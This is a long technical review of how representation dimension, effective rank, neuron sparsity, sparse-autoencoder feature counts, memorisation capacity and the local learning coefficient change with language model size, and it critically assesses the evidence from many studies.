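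The reversal happens because vectors for the same word cluster together. Suppose 10,000 texts end in 100 different nouns, with 100 texts for each. An estimator that compares the distances to the 8th and 16th neighbours mostly measures how one noun's vector varies with its context, while one that uses the 256th and 512th neighbours measures how different nouns are arranged. The switch begins when the farther neighbour's rank equals the number of texts per noun. Fewer nouns give a higher estimate before the switch and a lower one after it.

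Osman and colleagues found the switch at the predicted point in Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, but did not test much larger models. All Pythia models use the same tokenizer, so word variety shouldn't create a false difference between sizes if every model gets the same texts.

Each of the 17-word sentences ended in one of 50 nouns, so a sample of 10,000 had about 200 sentences per noun, and the nearest neighbors that TwoNN compared probably ended in the same noun. If so, the flat dimension estimate describes how a model's representation of one word varies with context. The arrangement of different words could still become more complex in larger models.

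The effect of shuffling a text on the dimension of its representations is unsettled. Cheng and colleagues found that shuffling the tokens of Wikipedia text raised the estimated dimension slightly, while Lee and colleagues found that shuffling the words of their sentences lowered it sharply. Both teams measured only the vector at the last token, so neither result covers other positions.

### Effective rank up to 90 billion parameters

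*When Less is More* (2026) reports the effective rank, rather than the intrinsic dimension, of vectors from larger models. These models compress a long text into a shorter series of "memory" vectors, so the measured vectors may not be typical of ordinary activations.

| Model | Width | Effective rank | Share of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | 857 | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 1,134 | 28% |
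| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 1,169 | 23% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 975 | 48% |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 4,096 | 1,149 | 28% |
| LLaMA-3.2-90B | 8,192 | 1,194 | 15% |

In the Qwen3 family, width grows fivefold while the rank grows by about a third. The number of directions in use therefore rises with model size but falls as a share of width, much as component counts do in circuits. In both families, the rank levels off just below 1,200. This plateau could reflect the texts or the sample as much as the models, since the covariance matrix of n vectors has a rank of at most n − 1.

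### Token embeddings

The table that converts tokens to vectors is part of a model's weights, so researchers can measure its dimension without running the model on any text. Kataiwa and colleagues did this for nine Pythia models, using the nearest-neighbour estimator they had tested on random vectors. The unused share is the fraction of the vectors' width that exceeds the estimated dimension.

| Model | Width | Estimated dimension | Unused share |
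|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 128 | 35 | 72% |
| 70M | 512 | 30 | 94% |
| 160M | 768 | 27 | 96% |
| 410M | 1,024 | 25 | 98% |
| 1B | 2,048 | 37 | 98% |
| 1.4B | 2,048 | 32 | 98% |
| 2.8B | 2,560 | 34 | 99% |
| 6.9B | 4,096 | 78 | 98% |
| 12B | 5,120 | 122 | 98% |

The dimension falls as models grow to 410M parameters, changes little up to 2.8B and then more than triples, although Kataiwa and colleagues say that it grows with model size. The unused share settles at about 98 per cent from 410M onward.

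That share is probably too high. The same formula would give 57 per cent unused dimensions for the random vectors, which filled all 300, and the error grows in wider spaces. The jump in the two largest models is also hard to interpret. Embeddings start out random, and in the models up to 1.4B the estimate dropped sharply early in training and then more slowly. The 12B model had far less training per parameter, so some of its higher dimension could be left over from the random start. The researchers did not track training in the larger models.

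They also tried to check the estimate by fine-tuning the 410M model's embeddings with LoRA, a method that restricts the change in a weight matrix to a chosen number of directions. Results were clearly worse with fewer than the estimated 25 directions and slightly better with more. This gives the estimate some support, but the test only covers the directions needed to adapt to one collection of text. The original embeddings could use many others.

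### Fine-tuning with a few hundred numbers

An older line of work uses "intrinsic dimension" for the number of free parameters that fine-tuning needs. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, restricted training to a small random subspace:

new parameters = original parameters + P × z

Here z is a list of d trainable numbers and P is a fixed random matrix that spreads them over all the model's parameters. They looked for the smallest d that reached 90 per cent of the score from ordinary fine-tuning. To judge whether two sentences are paraphrases, BERT-base needed 1,608 numbers, BERT-large 1,037, RoBERTa-base 896, and RoBERTa-large 207.

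The intrinsic dimension generally fell as parameter count rose, across BERT, RoBERTa and several other model families. The models also differed in their training. Aghajanyan and colleagues would have preferred to vary only size, but could not afford to train the models this required.

Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret d as the length of the task's description, given the model. Anyone who has the original model and the random seed for P needs only those d numbers to reproduce the fine-tuned version. A small d means that the pretrained model is already close to doing the task. If it could do the task perfectly from the start, d would be zero, however complicated the model was. A smaller d in larger models therefore doesn't show that they are internally simpler.

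"Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning" reports an experiment in which RoBERTa-base was retrained from scratch and the intrinsic dimension d was measured for six tasks during pretraining. The intrinsic dimension kept falling as pretraining continued, although the parameter count was constant and the model was building up structure from random weights.

### What wider MLPs add

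Changing the width of one component while keeping the rest the same helps show how a model uses extra width. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) took three small LLaMA-style base models, labelled 70M, 130M and 250M, and trained versions of each with between one and eight times as many MLP neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. They measured the effective rank of the neurons' activations using both the participation ratio, which they call the hard rank, and the entropy version, which they call the soft rank.

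| Neurons per stream dimension | 70M, hard | 70M, soft | 130M, hard | 130M, soft | 250M, hard | 250M, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 112 | 14 | 135 | 20 | 221 |
| 2 | 21 | 274 | 30 | 442 | 65 | 655 |
| 4 | 13 | 338 | 25 | 582 | 29 | 717 |
| 8 | 46 | 975 | 53 | 1,257 | 80 | 1,777 |

They fitted each rank to a power of the number of neurons. An exponent of 1 means that doubling the number of neurons doubles the rank, and an exponent of 0.5 means that it raises the rank by about 40 per cent. The soft-rank exponents were 0.88, 1.07 and 0.87, and the hard-rank exponents were 0.45, 0.60 and 0.41.

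Jha and Reagen conclude that the strongest directions saturate early and that extra width mainly adds weak ones. The second claim is better supported. In all three models, the hard rank is about four times as high with eight times as many neurons, so it hasn't stopped growing. It also changes erratically, falling in every model as width increases from two to four neurons per dimension. The error ranges on the three hard-rank exponents include 1, which would mean that hard rank grows in proportion to width. Better evidence that it grows more slowly is that the exponent stayed between 0.41 and 0.63 in all eight sets of models they could fit, including sets with the normalisation step in a different place.

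The two ranks can diverge. Suppose one direction always carries 10 per cent of the variance, and the other 90 per cent is spread evenly over the remaining directions. Increasing the number of remaining directions from 1,000 to 8,000 raises the hard rank only from 92 to 99, but raises the soft rank from about 690 to 4,500. Together these weak directions hold most of the variance, so the low variance of each one doesn't mean that a model could do without them all.

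The ranks also depend on how a model is trained. When Jha and Reagen put normalisation after each component in the 250M model, the wider versions collapsed onto one or two directions and perplexity rose above 1,400. Constraining the size of the MLP weights fixed this, and the wider models then did better than the narrow one.

*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) raises the more basic concern that the number of components may change when someone rewrites a model without altering what it computes. In a LLaMA-style MLP, for example, multiplying a neuron's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output the same but raises that neuron's variance a hundredfold. If the neuron was one of the ten strong directions in the earlier example, the participation ratio drops from 12 to 1.2.

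### Weak directions and rare features

Low variance can also mean that a direction is rarely needed. If a feature is present on a share q of tokens and moves the vector by a length a when it appears, its variance is

q(1 − q)a²

A feature that is present half the time and moves the vector by 2 has a variance of 1. A feature that appears on one token in 10,000 and moves the vector by 10 has a variance of only 0.01, even though its effect when present is five times as large. It would appear about once in a sample of 10,000 vectors, so it would hardly affect a nearest-neighbour estimate either.

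Larger models might use the weak directions in their representations for thousands of features for rare words and facts, or these directions might contain little except noise. Counts of dimensions can't distinguish between these possibilities. A low dimension also doesn't limit the number of features, because superposition lets features share dimensions. To test whether the weak directions hold such features, a researcher could remove them in models of several sizes and measure the loss separately on rare words and facts.

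### Less information in each dimension

A wider model might also use its extra dimensions to represent the same information more reliably. In *Representations as Language*, Conklin and Smith (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on tasks such as turning questions about films into database queries. They did ten training runs at each of three widths: 64, 128 and 256. They then divided the range of each dimension into equal bins, calculated the entropy of the values, and averaged it over dimensions. By the end of training, the wider models had lower entropy per dimension, meaning their values were less evenly spread over the range.

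Conklin and Smith compare this to Morse code, which uses long signals made from very few symbols. To distinguish 4,096 items, a model could use 2 dimensions with 64 levels each, or 12 dimensions with 2 levels each. Both carry 12 bits, but the second carries only 1 bit per dimension instead of 6. Its levels can also be much further apart, so a small disturbance is less likely to turn one item into another. On this account, removing some of the added dimensions would make the representation less robust, even though each dimension carries less information.

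However, the wider models separated different uses of the same word more cleanly and performed better on unfamiliar combinations of words, so they did not simply hold the same content in more space. The entropy is also an average over single dimensions, so it does not measure how the dimensions vary together. A wider model could therefore hold less information per dimension and still hold more in total.

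## How many distinct features larger models represent

Because of superposition, researchers can't tell how many features a model represents from the dimension of its activations, so they have tried to count the features more directly. In one method, they choose a known property, such as a text being in French, and test how few neurons are enough to detect it. In the other, they train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations using only a few entries from a large dictionary, and count the useful entries.

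Both methods give some evidence that larger models have more features, and finer-grained ones, but neither yet gives a number that can be reliably compared between model sizes. The results mainly concern structural complexity, since finding a feature doesn't show whether removing it would hurt the model's performance.

### Searching for known features

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included the language of a text, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, and facts about people such as their occupation. For each feature and layer, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. Theirs could use at most k of the layer's MLP neurons:

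score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ + b

The a's are the neurons' activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the score is high when the feature is present. The researchers began with 256 neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights, retrained, and repeated this until one neuron remained. If one neuron predicts the feature almost as well as 256 do, the model represents that feature sparsely.

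They graded each probe by its F1 score on new examples:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it detects. A high F1 score, which combines the two, can still give the wrong idea of what a neuron responds to. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that scored above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations and section headings accounted for the rest.

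Suppose the neuron fires on both titles and headings, and that titles make up one token in 1,000 and headings one in 500. In a test with 1,000 title tokens and 1,000 random other tokens, about two of the others will be headings, so the neuron's precision for titles is 99.8 per cent. But in ordinary text, two thirds of its activations would be on headings.

Some features have no dedicated neuron. In the early layers, the researchers found single neurons that fired for compound words such as "social security" but also for many unrelated phrases. These neurons had seemed to detect the compound words almost perfectly until the researchers ran the models on a wider range of text. Adding up the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from all the other word combinations they observed.

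For example, if one neuron fires for phrases A, B and C, a second for A, D and E, and a third for A, F and G, their total is 3 for phrase A and 1 for every other phrase. The overlap causes little interference because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token. A layer can therefore detect far more phrases than it has neurons, so counting its neurons would understate how many features it represents.

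### What happens to a feature as models grow

On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, but the trend differed greatly between kinds of feature. Larger models represented programming languages and facts about people more sparsely, while the sparsity of parts of speech and compound words hardly changed with model size. For some of the simplest features, such as capitalisation or spacing, the smallest models seemed to use the fewest neurons.

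Gurnee and colleagues suggest two reasons larger models may represent more distinct features. Larger models may learn rarer features that smaller ones leave out, while the common features look much the same at every size. They may also split a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and words capitalized for emphasis online.

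Splitting makes a larger model look worse on this test. Suppose half of all capitalised words are abbreviations, and the larger model has a neuron that detects exactly those. As a detector of all capitalised words, that neuron has perfect precision but a recall of 0.5, so its F1 score is 0.67. The small model's neuron, which detects every capitalised word, would score 1. The larger model distinguishes more kinds of capitalised word, but a researcher who tested only for capitals would conclude that it represents capitals less cleanly.

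The number of candidate neurons creates the opposite bias. A layer has 2,048 MLP neurons in the 70M model and 16,384 in the 6.9B model, and the researchers reported the best layer for each model. Across all layers, the larger model has about 43 times as many neurons that might happen to match a given label. Testing on new examples guards against probes that have memorised their training set, but a neuron that responds to a related property can still match the label on those examples.

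A probe that needs several neurons is also ambiguous. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for a person's sex and for whether the person is alive. A model with those two neurons and one for football could identify living female footballers by combining the three, without superposition or a dedicated feature for that group. A probe for that group would look much the same as one that combines three overlapping neurons.

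### One French neuron at two sizes

An ablation in the same study bears more directly on redundancy. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that fire almost only on French text and set them to zero one at a time. Zeroing one such neuron raised the loss on French text by 8 per cent on average in the 70M model, compared with 0.2 per cent in the 6.9B model.

The damage fell by a factor of 40 while the total number of neurons rose by a factor of 43. The larger model may have about 40 neurons that do what one does in the smaller model, but its French neuron could also have a narrower function, or later layers could compensate for its removal. An equal percentage rise in loss also isn't equal harm at both sizes. The experiment shows only that a single French neuron is much closer to removable in the larger model.

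Probing is badly suited to counting French neurons. A probe that already has one good neuron gains almost nothing from a second with the same information, so a search for the smallest set leaves the second one out. Gurnee and colleagues note that a researcher would have to repeatedly remove the neurons already found and search again. The number of rounds before the probe fails would be a useful measure of duplication that could be compared across the Pythia models.

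### How a sparse autoencoder builds its dictionary

Probes can find only the features that a researcher thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a version that takes a vector x from the residual stream and computes

z = TopK(W₁(x − b))

x̂ = W₂z + b

The list z has one number for each dictionary entry, and there are often many times more entries than coordinates in x. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W₂ is a direction in the residual stream, so x̂ is a weighted sum of k directions plus a constant. Training adjusts the matrices and the constant b to minimise the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Researchers hope each direction will correspond to one feature of the model, because a few real features should be the most compact way to describe each vector.

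Many dictionary entries may never be used. Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of entries could be dead, meaning they had not fired in 10 million tokens. They reduced this to 7 per cent in a 16-million-entry dictionary for GPT-4 by using better initial weights and an extra training term. The cutoff matters if the count is meant to include rare features, because an entry for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens would usually count as dead.

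Gao and colleagues also compared models of increasing size that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With 32 active entries per token, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and enlarging the dictionary reduced the error more slowly. Both results would be expected if larger models represent more features.

A larger model could also need a larger autoencoder dictionary without representing any new features. Suppose a small model has 32 features active on each token and a larger one has 64, all equally strong and at right angles to one another. An autoencoder that uses 32 entries per token, each for one feature, would leave half of the larger model's vector unexplained. It could reduce the error by adding entries for common pairs of features, but this would make the dictionary larger. Larger models may also contain more unstructured noise, which Gao and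 colleagues consider a possible reason why the error levels off above zero.

### Dictionary counts from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, counted dictionary entries for four models. Most autoencoders read a single layer, but ScopeSAE picks one layer for each token, from roughly the middle half of the model, based on how strongly the vector there affects the next prediction. It then trains one dictionary on all the chosen vectors. The last column below is calculated from the others.

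| Model | Width | Dictionary entries | Active per token | Entries counted as interpretable | Share of dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 7,168 | 32 | 433 | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 16,384 | 64 | 5,319 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 28,672 | 128 | 13,229 | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 32,768 | 128 | 14,022 | 43% |

The number of distinct features rises 32-fold from the smallest model to the largest, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that larger models contain more structure that a dictionary can capture. But the dictionary's size is always eight times the model's width, so the highest possible count also rises more than fourfold. Most of the remaining increase comes from the 0.5B model's very low count. Between the two Llama models, the count grows 2.6-fold while the dictionary doubles in size.

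The low figure may have a technical cause. An entry counts as "interpretable" here if its activation exceeds 15 and it has at least four contexts in 10 million tokens of text. GPT-4o rated the meaning of only 100 sampled entries per method. Before training, the researchers rescale every vector so that its coordinates have a standard deviation of 1, which makes its squared length equal to the model's width. If each dictionary direction has length 1, as is usual, an activation of 15 contributes 225 (15²) to that squared length, which is a quarter of the total in the 0.5B model and about 5 per cent in the 8B model.

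The average active entry should be about equally strong in all four models, because the number of active entries grows with the width. But a single entry can exceed that average by much less in a narrow model, so the filter is probably stricter for the 0.5B model. In that model, 99.9 per cent of entries fired at least once, so the count is low because few of them passed the filter.

The number of interpretable entries found depends partly on the method. In Llama-3.2-1B, with the same dictionary size, an ordinary autoencoder on one layer gave between 2,675 and 3,135, depending on the layer. ScopeSAE gave 5,319, and 5,579 after training on three times as much text. That extra training added only 260 entries, and the difference between the 7B and 8B models is about as small.

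Zeng and colleagues also checked for redundancy within the dictionary by measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between entries, which was 0.04 in the 0.5B model and 0.01 in the 8B model. This difference is weak evidence that small models have more duplicated features, because random directions also become closer to perpendicular as width grows, and would average about 0.027 and 0.012 at these widths. The average is also a poor way to detect duplicates. If every entry in a dictionary of 16,384 had an exact twin, each entry would have one perfect match among 16,383 comparisons, which would add only about 0.00006 to the average.

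### Why entries are not features

Even if every model's autoencoder had the same settings, the number of entries would not equal the number of features. An autoencoder describes activations with a list of straight directions, but some features are curved. For example, Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes how models arrange the days of the week and the months in loops, and the years of history along a smooth curve.

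Suppose a feature can take any value around a circle, and that the autoencoder uses one active entry to represent it. With evenly spaced entries, the average share of the squared length that it misses is:

| Entries around the circle | Average error |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18% |
| 8 | 5.0% |
| 16 | 1.3% |
| 32 | 0.3% |

Each doubling of the number of entries for a feature cuts the error to about a quarter, so training keeps rewarding more of them. Three entries could reconstruct the feature perfectly if two were active at once, but the second would take up another of the k active places. Given a larger dictionary, an autoencoder may therefore use many of the new entries to describe one curve more finely, and a researcher who counted them would report dozens of features where the model has one.

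Features that don't curve can also take up more entries as the dictionary grows. An entry for French text may split into separate entries for French nouns, French law and French recipes. Gao and colleagues observe that features become sparser and more specific in larger autoencoders. They also point out that a dictionary of unlimited size could have an entry for every possible direction. It could then reconstruct every vector perfectly with a single active entry, but would reveal nothing about the model. Enlarging the dictionary therefore doesn't, by itself, lead to a correct count of features.

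Researchers have obtained plausible-looking features from transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. One proposed explanation is that text itself has many sparse, overlapping properties, and a random network preserves much of that structure. Some features of trained models clearly come from learning, but the usual summary scores often don't show whether a dictionary has captured them. Comparing model sizes would require a random network of each size as a baseline, because a wider random network might also yield more dictionary entries.

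Dictionaries also leave out part of what a model represents. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstruction from their 16-million-entry autoencoder, the loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. The same autoencoder scored 98.2 per cent on a more common measure, which compares this increase in loss with the increase from setting the activations to zero. The remaining 1.8 per cent may contain many of the rare features that distinguish a large model from a small one, so a count of dictionary entries could miss them.

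### The dispute over mixed neurons

Researchers turned to autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed uninterpretable. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as polysemantic, responding to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. A well-known example in the image model InceptionV1 is a neuron that fires for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. If superposition causes such mixtures, features can greatly outnumber neurons, and researchers have to separate the features before counting them.

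In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. He works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, and had helped establish the older view. He says the cat and car neuron detects a pointed V shape, which both images contain. He thinks most apparent mixtures arise as a neuron's function expands to related patterns. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself".

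In *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Hindustan Times reported his estimate that about 70 per cent of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, have one main meaning. For the larger Qwen3-32B, his preliminary estimate is that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" have one main job, 7 per cent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. The blogger thezvi quotes him in *I Can See Everything* as writing that bigger models learn narrower neurons.

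If that is right, it supports the idea that larger models divide features more finely, as Gurnee and colleagues proposed. But the step from 70 to 90 per cent is weak evidence of a trend with size. The 90 per cent counts poles, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, which Cammarata judges separately. If poles were clean independently of each other, only about 81 per cent of neurons would have both poles clean, and the two poles might still have unrelated functions. The models also come from different developers and differ in architecture, which matters a great deal by Cammarata's own evidence. Changing the architecture of InceptionV1, with the same model size and training data, raised the share of interpretable neurons in the last layer from almost none to 99 or 100 per cent.

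Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and worked on *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, objected that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK, in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, reported that several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him. The definition matters because anyone who searches long enough can find a description that covers two inputs, and a broad enough description would make every neuron count as clean.

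One remedy is to test whether a description of a neuron predicts when it will fire. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They found that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely, though there were exceptions, such as a neuron that fires for Colorado and, rarely, for tornadoes. When searching for circuits, Arora and colleagues likewise found neurons to be as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features.

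*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, Anthropic) examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. These inputs are otherwise unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Across the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

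That evidence is harder to dismiss than a list of inputs. A neuron always adds the same vector, varying only in strength and sign, so a neuron that served two unrelated features would tend to add something for both whenever it fired. But the result depends on the tool that translates vectors into words. If a neuron contributed a little to each of fifty phrases, like the neurons that jointly detect "social security", none of those phrases might stand out in the translation.

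The two sides have also studied different models. Gurnee and colleagues took their clearest examples of overlapping neurons from the early layers of Pythia models with 70 million and 1 billion parameters, while the newer work concentrates on models with 8 billion or more. Small models may actually mix concepts more because they have fewer neurons. Testing this would require applying the same definition of a clean neuron, and the same test of neuron descriptions, to every model size in a single family.

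Features would be easier to count if each neuron had one clear meaning, but several neurons can share the same meaning. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Some of them may substitute for one another, and others may each supply a different part of the answer. Knowing what each neuron means isn't enough to tell which ones are substitutes, so a model with ten times as many readable neurons could have far fewer than ten times as many distinct features.

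## How much information parameters hold and how many are in use

To count features, researchers must decide what counts as one. They can avoid that decision by instead measuring how many bits of information a model has stored, or how many of its parameters the training data determine. The largest number of bits a model can store measures its capacity. The number of determined parameters is closer to structural complexity, because it depends on what the model has learned. Neither number directly tests whether a part of the model can be removed, is duplicated, or can be substituted.

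### Storage measured with random data

A model that answers a sum correctly may have memorised the answer or learned arithmetic. To measure storage alone, researchers train models on random data, which they can only memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Picking one of 2,048 tokens takes 11 bits, so each string contains 704 bits. If the trained model gives the right token a probability p, an efficient code needs only −log₂ p bits for it, and the model must have supplied the rest:

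stored bits = 704 × number of strings − sum of −log₂ p over all tokens

Each token carries 11 bits of information, so a model that has stored nothing gives the correct token a probability of 1/2,048. If the model raises that probability to 1/2 for every token, it has stored 10 of every 11 bits. Morris and colleagues enlarged the dataset until the total number of bits stored stopped rising, and took that maximum as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for 36,000 complete strings. This is 3.65 bits per parameter.

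Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the storage of facts. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random sex, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. The facts about one person contain

log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits

and the name adds a few more. They presented the facts as short biographies in English but counted only the loss on names and facts, so the models got no credit for predicting the wording around them.

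### Rates from half a bit to nearly four

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 appearances, the rate fell to about 1 bit per parameter. A later paper in the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), uses 100 appearances to compare architectures, because longer training mostly evens out their differences.

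Morris and colleagues' models, which had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit training and 3.83 with 32-bit training. Doubling the memory for each parameter therefore increased the information stored by only 9 per cent. Allen-Zhu and Li instead reduced the precision after training. Their models lost nothing at 8-bit precision, but at 4-bit precision they stored only 0.7 bits per parameter.

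Three papers give further rates. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy used random strings of 100 zeros and ones in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026). *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a test with random labels. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues used random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026).

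| Data | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Random token strings | Any improvement in the predicted probabilities | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Biographies, 1,000 appearances | Any improvement in the predicted probabilities | 2.0 to 2.3 |
| Biographies, 100 appearances | Any improvement in the predicted probabilities | about 1 |
| Random facts | Recall of every fact in the dataset | 2.0 to 2.2 |
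| Random labels | Any improvement in the predicted probabilities | 0.8 |
| Random binary strings | Strings predicted with 90% accuracy | 0.5 to 1 |

The rates differ about sevenfold, so the constant depends heavily on the task and the training. Nguyen and colleagues made some strings much more common than others, and even in their longest runs the rarest appeared only about 40 times. Basareh and colleagues showed each fact up to 40,000 times and still got little more than 2 bits, so more repetition alone probably doesn't explain the higher rate for random token strings. Their stricter test gave no credit for partly remembered facts, which may have lowered the figure.

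*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the usual range and uses factual capacity to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. That range alone means that estimates from the same number of stored bits could differ by a factor of two.

### Does capacity grow faster than the parameter count?

Basareh and colleagues dispute that storage grows only in proportion to parameters. They tuned one-layer models extensively and looked for the narrowest one that could recall a whole dataset. The required width grew with the logarithm of the number of facts, so the parameters outside the token table grew far more slowly than the facts. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as they say earlier researchers did, those parameters grew faster than the facts.

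But the token table in these models has a row for every entity, so it grows with the dataset. At 49,920 facts, it holds 99 per cent of the parameters. The facts contain about 700,000 bits, and only 4,617 parameters lie outside the table. To store all the facts, those parameters would have to hold about 150 bits each, which is impossible with 16-bit or 32-bit weights, so most of the information must be in the table. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, the rate rose at first and then levelled off between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter.

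A model storing 9,216 facts needed a width of 6 when the facts were about 9,216 entities, and a width of 45 when they were about 96. Despite this difference, the two models hold about 2.2 and 1.8 bits per parameter if the table is included. The dispute is therefore mostly about which parameters to count.

### An 8-billion-parameter model and its training text

Meta trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Morris and colleagues put the size of that text at around 7 terabytes. This is less than half a byte per token, so it is presumably a compressed size.

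| | At 2 bits per parameter | At 3.6 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 2 gigabytes | 3.6 gigabytes |
| Capacity as a share of the text | 1/3,500 | 1/1,900 |
| Capacity per training token | 0.0011 bits | 0.0019 bits |

These figures are long extrapolations, since the model is 16 times as large as the largest in the biography tests and 400 times as large as the largest trained on random strings. Even if the estimates are wrong by a factor of ten, the model could memorise only a small part of its training text. It has to predict the rest from patterns that many texts share.

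When Morris and colleagues trained small models on a small amount of web text, the models memorised it. Their predictions of new text began to improve only once the dataset held more information than the model could store. With enough training text, a model given the start of a training passage reproduced the rest no more often than it did for passages it had never seen.

### What a constant rate implies

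If models can store the same number of bits per parameter at every size, a model with ten times the parameters can store ten times as many bits. The measure counts a fact once, however many copies the model keeps, so if larger models kept more copies of each fact, their rate would fall, other things being equal. A constant rate is therefore evidence against duplication growing with size, at least in models filled to capacity. It doesn't rule out duplication, because models of every size could store each fact twice. It also doesn't show how much of its capacity an ordinary model uses.

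The rate also doesn't show how a model organises what it stores. Allen-Zhu and Li got about 2 bits per parameter even from models with no MLPs, so very different components can hold the same amount. They also got nearly the same rate whether they trained models on many rewordings of each biography or on a single version. But a model trained on a single version may be able to recite a biography and still be almost unable to answer questions about it, such as when the person was born.

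Larger models have more room to store strings, and Nguyen and colleagues found that they also needed fewer repetitions to memorise each one. When the researchers replaced all the strings halfway through training, the models learned the new ones faster than the first set. In one-layer models, the attention heads had learned to pass on information that identifies a string, and the MLPs stored what came next. Restoring the old MLP weights while keeping the newer attention weights brought back some recall of the old strings. The attention heads had therefore learned something reusable even from random data, which a count of stored strings does not measure.

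In models trained on ordinary text, increasing size seems to improve knowledge more than grammar. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) reports that scores for factual knowledge rose twice as steeply with the logarithm of parameter count as scores for linguistic competence. Part of the gap may come from the tests, since the smallest model already scored 0.57 on language, which left less room to improve than its 0.23 on facts.

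### Parameters that the data pin down

Storage tests fill a model with artificial data. The local learning coefficient, or LLC, applies to a model as it is. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the trained model's. As ε shrinks, so does this volume, usually as

volume ∝ ε^λ

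where λ is the LLC. Suppose that a model has d parameters and that moving in any direction raises the loss with the square of the distance. The settings within ε then fill a d-dimensional ball with a radius proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ is d/2. Moving in a free direction doesn't change the loss at all, so it adds nothing to λ.

If a model's output depends only on the product of its two parameters, w₁ and w₂, and the right product is 1, the extra loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)². This is zero at (1, 1), (2, 0.5), (4, 0.25) and every other point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1. The settings whose extra loss is below ε form a strip along this curve, with a width proportional to √ε. The strip's area is therefore proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ, the exponent, is 1/2. If the loss pinned down both parameters, λ would be 1.

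| Extra loss | Trained setting | Area shrinks as | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | (0, 0) | ε | 1 |
| (w₁w₂ − 1)² | (1, 1) | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| (w₁w₂)² | (0, 0) | ε^(1/2) × log(1/ε) | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | (0, 0) | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

In the third row, two lines of perfect settings cross at the trained setting. The extra room near the crossing adds the logarithm, but λ stays the same. The last row, an example from Lau and colleagues, shows that λ can be lower still when the loss is very flat near its minimum, so λ is not simply a count of parameters.

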